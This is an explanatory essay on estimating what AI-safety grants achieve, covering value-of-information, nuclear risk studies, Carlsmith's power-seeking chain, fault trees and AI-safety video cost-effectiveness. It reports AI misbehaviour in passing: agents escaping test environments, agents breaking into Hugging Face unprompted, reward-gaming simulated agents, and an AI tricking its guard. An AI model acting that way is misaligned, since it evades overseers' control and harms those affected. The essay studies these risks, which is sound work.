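| 100 percent | A, worth 4 | B, worth 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

A study has value only above 62.5 percent accuracy, the point where a negative report makes A and B equally good. If the study's cost comes out of the same $10 million, and a smaller grant achieves proportionally less, the foundation could spend up to about $1.5 million on the 80 percent study, or $2.7 million on the perfect one, before it would have done better to choose A at once. Most studies cost far less than that. The claim that analysis is cheap therefore holds only for studies that could change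 the choice, since no other study is worth paying for.

A weather forecaster's accuracy can be measured over thousands of forecasts, but nobody can establish a figure like 80 percent that way for studies of what prevents an AI catastrophe. Suppose the foundation believes that the researchers are right 80 percent of the time when the true figure is 60. After a negative report it switches to B, although A is still worth more. Its expected result is 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.95, slightly worse than with no study. If the researchers are right only half the time, the result falls to 1.75. An overrated study can thus lower the expected result by nearly as much as a good one raises it, even before subtracting what the study costs.

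Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs). As in the example above, Barrett's limit on research spending is the amount at which risk reduction per dollar, with the research included, falls to what it would have been without it. The value of preventing a catastrophe again cancels out, which helps because, as Barrett notes, published values range from $10 billion to infinity.

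His illustration compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, which would cost $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone, which would cost $1.8 trillion. If asteroids and comets are the only dangers in the model, deflection reduces about 20 times as much risk per dollar as food storage and has a 99.9 percent chance of being the better buy. Adding nuclear war reverses the ranking, because stored food would also help after a war. Food storage then reduces about two and a half times as much risk per dollar as deflection and has an 80 percent chance of being the better buy. Perfect information about the risks and the measures would be worth $400 million in the narrower model and $2 billion in the wider one.

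Barrett calls the example highly idealised. He does not model AI, and no real study would provide perfect information. His formula can also assign value to research that leaves the choice unchanged, which is worth nothing under the textbook definition, so his dollar figures don't measure only the benefit of better choices. The reversal is more useful to the foundation than the dollar figures because it shows that leaving one danger out of a model can change which option ranks first, and an analyst can test for that in an afternoon.

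Which information is useful also depends on the goal. *The Value of Information in a Risk Management Approach to Climate Change* starts from how much risk of catastrophe society is willing to accept. On that approach, analysts should value research by how it changes the probability of exceeding a chosen policy target.

### Four analyses that came before the accident

People had to reason in advance about nuclear weapons and reactors because they couldn't safely test them to failure. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) traces Bostrom's example, the fear of igniting the atmosphere, to 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in air and water. A Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, LA-602, contains the calculation that rules this out. Hackaday places the report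 before the first bomb test in July 1945, but IF PAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, dates it to April 1946. The physicists who went ahead with the test relied on earlier versions of the argument.

A fire of this kind spreads only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. The report compares the energy released when nitrogen nuclei fuse with the energy that hot electrons radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Konopinski and his co-authors deliberately overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the worst temperature they were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have made the air that hot. The report concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started,"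 as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Much larger bombs have since confirmed this analysis. It was more tentative than people later remembered, and ended with a call for further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. In a 1991 interview quoted by the forum user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible."

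American weapons designers got a different prediction badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, two and a half times as much. (*Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, a mailing-list post by Clark (2001), gives the expected yield as 5 megatons at most, which would make the error threefold.) The fuel contained lithium-6, which the designers counted on to produce tritium for the fusion reaction, and lithium-7, which they assumed would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons turn lithium-7 into tritium as well. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

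The designers of Castle Bravo understood nuclear physics about as well as anyone alive, and their calculation still failed, so known physics was not enough. To show that the atmosphere was safe, Konopinski and his colleagues needed only to show that energy losses were larger than gains, so they could push every unknown towards danger and see whether the conclusion survived. The bomb's designers needed an actual figure for its yield, and their model left out the reaction that mattered, which more careful work on the model's existing inputs would not have fixed. An estimate of what an AI safety grant achieves is also an actual figure, and it carries the same chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

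The Reactor Safety Study used another resource, failure records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in 1975 as WASH-1400, before any large commercial reactor had melted down. Norman Rasmussen's team broke a meltdown into smaller events, such as a pump failing to start or an operator missing a step. They took the frequency of each event from experience where they could, then combined the frequencies along branching diagrams of how an accident might unfold. They concluded that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

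In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not tell whether the central estimates were too high or too low. Some of the data were thin, and the method did not handle human error well, or single causes that disable several safety systems at once. In January 1979 the Commission said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March, when a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so it had done better at identifying dangers than at estimating the total risk.

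Experience has since provided a rough check on that number. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the study's rate, though the study examined only two American designs.

Failure records don't help much if the people in charge ignore them. Price recounts that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. In 1986, engineers at the booster rocket supplier warned against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. The Shuttle eventually lost two of its 135 flights. Price points out that *Challenger*'s engineers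 had designed the parts they were worried about, and that institutions existed to hear their warning, though those institutions failed. With AI, nobody has yet built the system in question, and there are still no institutions to hear such warnings.

### Which of these advantages AI has

Engineers can use known physics to calculate how many operations a cluster of chips can perform in a month and how much power it will draw, so they can tell whether a data centre could break a cap on training. No comparable theory predicts what an AI system will do from the number of operations used to train it.

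Some components have failure records. Security specialists have decades of data on software flaws and careless staff, and the breaches of 2026 began a record of AI agents leaving their test environments. An analyst could use these data to estimate how often a current system will escape from a given enclosure, much as Rasmussen's team did for pumps and valves. Nobody has records of what a system much more capable than people would try to do, or of whether governments would keep to a treaty on AI. Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed track record. Carlsmith also warns that a system with goals of its own might look for the failure that the analysts forgot, which a pump doesn't do.

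Assuming the worst and checking whether the conclusion survives, which worked for the atmosphere, suits containment best. If nobody trains a system above a certain size, no system of that size can do harm, whatever its goals would have been. But this covers only the training runs that the ban stops, not secret projects or methods that get the same capability from less computing power. Safety research is harder to defend this way, because the worst assumption is that its methods stop working on stronger systems, which would make its value zero. A campaign depends on how officials respond, and the only obvious worst case is that their response makes things worse.

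The reactor study is somewhat encouraging because the foundation needs a ranking, and rankings can be useful even when totals are unreliable. However, Rasmussen's team was comparing accidents within one kind of machine, so many of the errors affected both sides of each comparison. A campaign and a research group reduce risk through different chains of events, so an error about how legislators respond to voters distorts the estimate for the campaign but not the one for the research group.

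## How is an estimate built, and where do its probabilities come from?

Nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe. Analysts therefore break it into events that are easier to think about, give each one a probability, and combine the results. A probability tree does this by branching wherever things could turn out differently. Luke Muehlhauser published a small one in 2012. It has a single fork, for which of five events comes first:

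- friendly AI, meaning very capable AI whose goals suit humanity: 0.01;
- unfriendly AI, just as capable but without such goals: 0.52;
- whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software: 0.07;
- doom from some other cause: 0.35;
- anything else: 0.05.

Only one event can come first, and the last entry covers whatever the others leave out, so the probabilities add up to 1. Muehlhauser chose them to show how a tree works, not as a forecast.

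An intervention enters the tree as a new fork. Muehlhauser's example is a "private push", in which a private backer who cares about safety spends at least $30 billion on brain emulation within 30 years. Such a backer might succeed before any government did, copy safety researchers into software, and have them work out how to build friendly AI in time. Say that friendly AI comes first with probability 0.04 if the push happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and that a grant raises the chance of the push from 10 to 12 percent (all invented). The grant then makes friendly AI more likely by

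(0.12 − 0.10) × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.0006,

or six basis points.

One reader of the tree noticed that the probabilities in the version with the private push did not add up. The probabilities of the outcomes that follow a push must sum to 1, and so must those that follow no push. Otherwise, the difference between the branches may come from an arithmetic error. Other readers complained that Muehlhauser explained how to draw a tree but not how to choose the numbers, and doubted that a large collection of made-up probabilities would help anyone.

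The objection that matters most to a funder is that "Friendly AI comes first" lumps together cases with little in common. Ordinary commercial research might produce friendly AI by accident, and a project that aims for friendly AI might produce unfriendly AI instead. Nobody can therefore say how much a given effort would change the probability that friendly AI comes first. A more useful model needs events that people can debate one at a time.

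### A chain of six conditions

Carlsmith built such a model from six statements about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of his argument, also calculates how likely the scenario is to end at each step, as shown in the last column here.

| Statement | Probability if the earlier ones hold | All true so far | Story ends here |
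|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would gain it | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
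| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5.1 percent. These figures are from 2021, and Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent in May 2022. His reasons for the individual numbers have held up better than the total. The third is only 40 percent because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and because ordinary testing should catch many problems. In the fourth, he allows for smaller accidents that prompt people to act. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

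For example, a foundation might spend $100 million on a research programme that makes safe systems easier to build, lowering the third probability from 40 to 39.6 percent (a relative drop of 1 percent) without changing the other five. The cost and the effect are both invented.

*P*<sub>0</sub> = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.400 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514

*P*<sub>1</sub> = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.396 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0509

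The risk falls by about five basis points, at a price of roughly $20 million each.

Cutting any factor in a product by 1 percent of its value cuts the total by 1 percent. If a campaign costing the same amount would cut the fourth probability by 2 percent of its value, it is twice as good as the research, even if the estimates of the other factors are badly wrong. The price per basis point of risk removed is less stable because it depends on the total risk. With a total risk of 10 percent, the research programme costs about $10 million per basis point. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every statement, his total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, which would put the price between $100 million at the lowest risk and $2.5 million at the highest.

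By contrast, equal cuts in percentage points lower the total by different amounts. Taking one point off the third probability (40%) lowers the total by 0.13 percentage points, while taking one point off the sixth (95%) lowers it by 0.05, because one point is a larger share of the smaller probability.

The one hundredth is the least certain number in the example. Carlsmith gives a value for *P*<sub>0</sub> but says he isn't addressing which interventions could lower it. Analysts who estimate the value of research often fill this gap by assuming how much each doubling of the research would achieve.

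### More than one route

A chain describes a single route to disaster. To cover several, engineers use a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) contrasts this with an event tree, which starts from one event and follows what happens as each safety measure works or fails. In a fault tree, an AND gate means every failure below it has to happen to cause the event above it, and an OR gate means one is enough. If two failures are independent and have probabilities *a* and *b*, the event above them has probability *a* × *b* with an AND gate and 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) with an OR gate.

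Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it could take over the world. Six conditions sit below an AND gate:

- such a process is possible;
- somebody builds the AI that starts it;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
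- nothing deters it.

Containment here means anything that stops the AI from gaining the power to take over, including measures that help humans keep up with it. Three of the six conditions split into more specific ones. For example, containment might fail because nobody tried it, or because the AI tricked the person guarding it.

Barrett and Baum combined the fault tree with an influence diagram to show what people could do about the risk. The influence diagram adds boxes for decisions, with arrows to the events whose probability each decision would change. For example, the box for a board that reviews risky research has arrows to the building of the AI and to the use of containment, so an analyst can count both effects. The drawback is that a single intervention can require many inputs. An analyst might need 30 numbers to evaluate encouraging safety research, because its box has a separate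 arrow for each combination of three approaches to safe goals, five ways for each to fail, and failure before or during the AI's self-improvement. Barrett and Baum supply none of these numbers, since finding defensible values would have taken far more research.

They also admit that in places they don't know which gate to draw. Developers might give an AI safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to correction, or take some other measure. It's unclear whether any one of these four would be enough or whether all are necessary, so the diagram has a gate marked "AND/OR?". The choice greatly changes the estimate. Suppose each measure has a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of the others (an invented figure). If any one is enough, protection fails only when all four fail, which has a probability of 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 0.8 percent. If all four are necessary, protection fails when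 at least one does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 percent.

Someone who thinks the two gates are equally likely can average the results and get 38 percent. But finding out which gate is right would change the estimate much more than halving every failure rate would, and would also change what to fund. A funder can back the most promising measure if one is enough, but if all are necessary, neglecting one wastes the money spent on the rest.

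*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the whole debate in this way. The project's software model, based on published arguments and conversations with experts, shows how the main disagreements about AI risk depend on one another. For instance, whether advanced AI will act like an agent affects whether it would try to redesign itself, which affects how fast it might improve. Users can add probabilities to the model.

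An arrow in the MTAIR map means that learning about one thing should change what you believe about another, even if neither causes the other. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but holding its needle up would not prevent the rain. To estimate what a grant achieves, a funder has to know which arrows represent causes.

Models of this kind are not yet practical tools for funders. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly to prioritize safety measures or compare policies.

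### Ranges in place of single figures

Monte Carlo simulation lets people enter a range for each input instead of a single number, since few who write down 40 percent mean exactly 40. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of totals shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs makes the total uncertain.

The third and fifth statements in the chain are both put at 40 percent. Suppose each is really either 20 or 60 percent, with even odds. If the computer draws them separately, their product is 4 percent a quarter of the time, 12 percent half the time and 36 percent a quarter of the time. The average is 16 percent, the same as 40 percent times 40 percent. Giving independent inputs ranges around the same averages does not change the expected value of their product. But the median here is only 12 percent, so an analyst who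 reports the simulation's median will understate the expected risk.

The average does change if the two inputs are correlated. For example, AI systems might be hard to control in general, so that both probabilities are 60 percent, or easy to control, so that both are 20 percent. The product would then be either 36 or 4 percent, which averages 20 percent if the two cases are equally likely. This correlation alone would raise the total for the whole chain from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. Carlsmith tried a rough simulation and noted that drawing from distributions misses some correlations of this kind.

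*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the MTAIR project, puts his chain into interactive software. It also uses the probabilities other researchers gave when they reviewed his argument for Open Philanthropy. The median reviewer's figures imply a 9.15 percent chance of catastrophe, but the reviewers disagreed widely, and a few were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about a tenth of experts would put the chance above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. The article calls this spread meta-uncertainty, because it is a probability distribution over people's probabilities. According to the article, probably no one could defend an expected value based on a single figure averaged from such different opinions. Funders who use one anyway may want to pull it towards a prior expectation, as statisticians do with noisy measurements.

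The article makes a stronger case for using models in debates. For decades, oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and government agencies disagreed about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. A shared model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations then agreed on a plan, which became state law. A shared model of AI risk would also show people which statement they disagree about, but they would have little to measure, whereas the oil platforms already existed.

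### Listing the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four routes:

- technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity;
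- oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail, so the risk is the product of four chances of failure, each of which assumes that the earlier routes have already failed. The table uses five sets of figures from the paper. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and show how much the risk would fall if a ban or alignment became one percentage point more likely to succeed.

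| Outlook | Chance that each route works, in the order above | Humanity destroyed | One more point for a ban | One more point for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90, 90, 90, 90% | 0.01% | 0.1 basis points | 0.1 basis points |
| Moderate optimist | 50, 50, 50, 50% | 6.25% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Alignment fan | 10, 20, 50, 40% | 21.6% | 27 | 43 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5, 30, 20, 10% | 47.9% | 68 | 60 |
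| Pessimist | 10, 10, 10, 10% | 65.6% | 73 | 73 |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each route's chance of failing, and so by a factor of 6,561 on the risk. If every route has between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of working, the risk is between 32 and 81 percent. Cappelen and colleagues give 24 percent for the lower end, apparently by mistake. These totals aren't comparable with the 5 percent from the chain, because they cover a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070 and count a drastic fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as failing to survive.

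This method appeals to funders because its routes correspond to things they can fund. Campaigns and treaty work make a ban more likely, while safety research mainly helps with alignment and oversight. The table can't show how much it would cost to raise either route's probability by a percentage point.

It also assumes that a funder can improve one route without affecting the others, which Cappelen and colleagues doubt. In their example, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody restricts further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. By preventing the first disaster, the research that improved oversight also made a ban less likely. An analyst who changes one probability and holds the other three fixed will miss this effect.

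### How the length of the list affects the answer

A long chain of conditions can make a catastrophe look less likely than it is, because people are generally reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If someone never gives any condition more than an 80 percent chance, multiplying the probabilities yields at most about 26 percent for six conditions and 7 percent for twelve, whatever the conditions are.

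Analysts also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier statements have come true. In the example where AI is either hard or easy to control, learning that the third statement is true raises the probability of the hard case from 50 to 75 percent, so the probability of the fifth statement should rise from 40 to 50 percent. An analyst who forgets this step multiplies 40 percent by 40 percent and gets a joint probability of 16 percent instead of the correct 20 percent.

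Catastrophe might also happen in ways the chain leaves out. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second statement. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe and would add a percentage point or two. As a check, he compressed the argument into three statements, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He didn't think this ruled out much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six statements.

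A short chain can err in the other direction by leaving out a condition that has to hold. If the fifth statement were missing, so that $1 trillion of damage led automatically to the loss of human control, the same figures would give 12.8 percent. Carlsmith defends long arguments on the grounds that some events require many things to go wrong, and that a forecaster who guesses the overall probability directly may overlook half of them.

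Listing the ways to survive reverses both effects. Each omitted route makes doom look more likely, and a person who is reluctant to give any route a very low chance will lower the estimated risk as the list grows. Cappelen and colleagues mention unlikely extra routes, such as hostile AI systems that hold each other in check, or humans who merge with AI. They leave it to readers to add a fifth entry for other possibilities. If that entry had a 30 percent chance of working, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25 to 4.4 percent. An analyst can guard against these effects by building the estimate both ways, over the same period and with the same definition of catastrophe. If the two totals are far apart, the choice of format is affecting the result.

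### Where the numbers come from

All of these methods combine probabilities that somebody has to supply. People can consult trends in AI performance to estimate the probability of the first statement in the chain. The other probabilities depend mostly on expert judgement, and the experts disagree unusually widely. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, one specialist may say 15 percent where another says 80, while two meteorologists rarely disagree that much about rain.

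An estimate also depends on who is asked. Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it, and that he is too. A survey of people who study the risk full-time will have the same problem, while a wider survey will include many people who have hardly thought about it.

Forecasting tournaments are meant to judge people by their record instead of their reputation. Organisers ask participants for probabilities on many questions and score them once the answers are known. People who do exceptionally well are called superforecasters. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that when organisers brought superforecasters together with AI safety specialists, the two groups agreed on many numerical predictions about future AI. They still disagreed about AI risk after discussing it. The superforecasters seem to have distrusted long,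 abstract arguments about disaster in general.

Questions that resolve soon can help show which of two forecasters is right about catastrophic risk only if the forecasters disagree on those questions too. Suppose one puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent, but both give a 70 percent chance that AI will pass some test by next year. Whatever happens, their scores will change by the same amount, so the result won't show which of them is right about catastrophe.

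The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. People who have underestimated AI progress probably also assign too low a probability to dangerous systems arriving before a given date.

But this correction applies mainly to the first statement. Even if the systems Carlsmith describes were certain to exist by 2070, his original figures for the other statements would give 7.9 percent instead of 5.1. Faster progress might also raise the later probabilities, by leaving less time for safety research and for governments to act. How much is again a matter of judgement, and being good at forecasting benchmarks does little to prepare someone to predict whether a powerful system will turn on people or whether governments will stop it.

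### Are the premises about power-seeking supported?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the third and fourth statements rest on weak foundations. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals, but this doesn't establish that agents will pursue it, because they usually care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An existential catastrophe requires AI systems that want power so badly, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower everyone to get it.

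Thorstad thinks examples of AI systems with faulty goals don't show this. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but harmless. In one well-known case, a simulated agent that scored points for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. These were simple systems with crude goals, and Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

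Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain mathematical model, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that we can learn little from counting possible sets of values about which set an AI will have after training. He says he would become a robber if someone swapped the values he places on helping an old lady across the street and on robbing her, but he doesn't have his current values by mere luck.

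He adds that the counting argument can be made to favour harmless behaviour. A designer could replace the single "off" state with a huge network of connected states in which the AI does nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to go there and stay.

The approach of Cappelen and colleagues suggests a reply, though they were not responding to this. They want those who dismiss the risk to say how humanity will survive, because survival stories can be as speculative as stories of destruction. Thorstad can be read as defending the alignment story. If his arguments persuaded the alignment fan in the table to raise that route's chance of working from 50 to 95 percent, the risk would fall from 21.6 to 2.2 percent, which is still 220 basis points. Cappelen and colleagues would resist that increase. They expect conflict because humans and AI systems may need the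 same resources, and because humans plan to control AI, which gives it a reason to oppose them.

What models say in conversation is also weak evidence of how they will act. A model that explains why an action is wrong may still take it during a long task, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Thorstad could fairly answer that breaking into a website falls far short of disempowering humanity.

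He also tests a stronger claim than the chain requires. He asks whether a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power, while the fourth statement says only that some systems in use will seek power and do great damage. If developers released 100 systems and each independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so (invented figures), the chance that at least one would is about 63 percent. But the other systems might help to stop it, which is one reason the fifth statement needs its own probability.

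An unproven premise is not necessarily improbable, and Thorstad offers no probabilities to replace the ones he criticises, so a reader whom he convinces still has to choose some. Lowering the third and fourth statements to 10 percent each would reduce the total from 5.1 to 0.2 percent. The $100 million research programme, which still cuts the third probability by a hundredth of its value, would then cost about $500 million per basis point instead of $20 million. It would compare exactly as before with a campaign that acts on another statement in the same chain, but less favourably with other causes. Thorstad himself concludes that doubts about the risk from AI make spending on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

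## What is awareness-raising worth?

A public campaign lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe only by changing what other people do. Suppose the foundation spends its $10 million on videos. People have to watch them, follow the argument, believe it and then act, perhaps by writing to a legislator or changing careers. If a million people watch, 5 percent of them change their minds and 2 percent of those act (invented figures), the campaign produces 1,000 actions. Those actions still have to lead to a new law or better research, and that law or research has to lower the risk.

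Researchers know far more about the early steps than the late ones.

| Step | What people have measured |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Views, minutes watched and costs, for about a dozen video channels |
| Understanding | Very little, since viewing figures show how long people watched but not what they learned |
| Changed belief | Surveys before and after a talk, and one advocacy group's surveys about its own articles |
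| Action | Emails that followed one video, and a few stories about careers |
| Changed policy or career | Events that a campaign may have helped to cause, but not its share in them |
| Changed risk | Nothing |

### Counting minutes

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put a price on the first step. They started with videos because anyone can see what a channel has made, whereas policy work is mostly out of sight and technical research is hard to judge. They have a stake in the result, because Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds videos of this kind and was considering funding more. They disclose this in the newsletter version of the study.

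Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × *Q*<sub>a</sub> × *Q*<sub>f</sub> × *Q*<sub>m</sub>

The first three terms give the minutes that people actually watched. The other three are weights:

- *Q*<sub>a</sub> is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. Normal values run from 0.1 to 100 and mostly fall between 1 and 10, though Abramovitch would go as high as a billion for an audience made up of the US president alone.
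- *Q*<sub>f</sub> is the fidelity of the message, meaning how important it is and how well it comes across. The yardstick is an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If two minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles, that video gets 0.5. Normal values run from 0.01 to 10.
- *Q*<sub>m</sub> is how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear, from −1 to 1. A donor who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development.

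Within their normal ranges, the first two weights alone can make one minute count a million times as much as another. The third weight depends on the donor, so two donors with the same viewing figures can rank the same channels differently.

A commenter, William Kiely, estimated the viewer minutes per dollar, before weighting, for the short film *Writing Doom*. The film is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views, so if people watched a third of it on average, they watched about 4.6 million minutes. If the film cost $20,000, the amount of a prize it won, that is 228 viewer minutes per dollar. Multiplying by weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.75, which are invented for this example, would give 342 QAVM per dollar.

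Abramovitch and Chen included the market value of unpaid work in each channel's costs and subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors. They estimated that the podcast Cognitive Revolution cost $750,000 and earned $500,000, so they calculated its score using a net cost of $250,000. Without the subtraction, the score would be a third as high. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score however few people watched it, and Abramovitch admits that this case somewhat breaks his formula. The subtraction is part of the reason he found channels with their own income near the top. Those channels may also have the least use for a donation.

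Good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch compares this with other ways to buy attention:

- paying people the world's average wage, about $6 an hour, to watch videos: 10 viewer minutes per dollar;
- promoting existing videos on YouTube, at 3 cents for a 15-second view: about 8;
- a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, at $8 million for 120 million viewers: about 8, or 24 QAVM with a weight of 3 for a mostly American audience.

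The first two figures are unweighted minutes, while the channels' scores are weighted, so the comparison is uneven. On Abramovitch's original figures, Miles's videos had cost $1 million and brought in 31.6 million minutes, or 32 unweighted minutes per dollar. That is three or four times the advertising figures, and the rest of Miles's lead comes from an audience weight of 12. However, the advertising figures leave out the cost of making the advertisement.

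A December 2025 retrospective by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit known for its career advice, allows a check without any weights. The nonprofit had made two long films about AI risk. Including staff time, an hour of viewing cost $0.11 for the first and $0.39 for the second, or about 545 and 154 unweighted minutes per dollar. Even the second film yielded 15 times as many minutes per dollar as paying people to watch.

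But these were hits. The team had expected the first film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it got 8.9 million. At 50,000 views of the same average length, an hour of viewing would have cost about $20, or three minutes per dollar, which is worse than advertising. Before the second film came out, Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours warned that it would probably do less well, and it got 2.7 million views. A funder who backs new channels also pays for the ones that fail. As the commenter Jamie Harris pointed out, a list of established YouTubers leaves out the people who tried and gave up.

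### The dispute over the scores

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Michaël Trazzi's short TikTok clips about AI produced 18 QAVM per dollar. Within a day, Trazzi objected that they had undercounted his minutes by an order of magnitude and overcounted his costs. He calculated 389 QAVM per dollar.

The disagreement about costs is one of principle. Trazzi had spent four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week, so he counted $8,000. Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and that the right figure was $26,000, paid or not. Otherwise, creators could raise their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Combining Trazzi's minutes with Abramovitch's costs gives a figure that neither of them published:

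| Minutes | Cost | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | $24,000 | 18 |
| Trazzi's correction | $26,000 | about 120 |
| Trazzi's correction | $8,000 | 389 |

Trazzi's costing describes what the past grant bought. Abramovitch's is the better guide for a funder deciding on the next grant, because people who start out unpaid usually want a salary later.

The weights affect the score more than either correction does. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's clips a combined weight of 0.1. Trazzi first proposed 2, then cut this to 1 after Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google, doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much of an argument. Using 1 instead of 0.1 multiplies the score by ten, and viewing data cannot show which weight is right.

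Miles also pointed out that the study had left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile, and had put his costs at $1 million when he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He calculated that it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, so a factor of about 3.3 comes from the same disagreement over unpaid time.

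Other commenters questioned whether minutes watched are the right unit. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, although the second option involves more minutes. Michael Dickens thought that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch agreed that the value of extra minutes declines, but thought the decline was slight, and asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video shorter than a minute.

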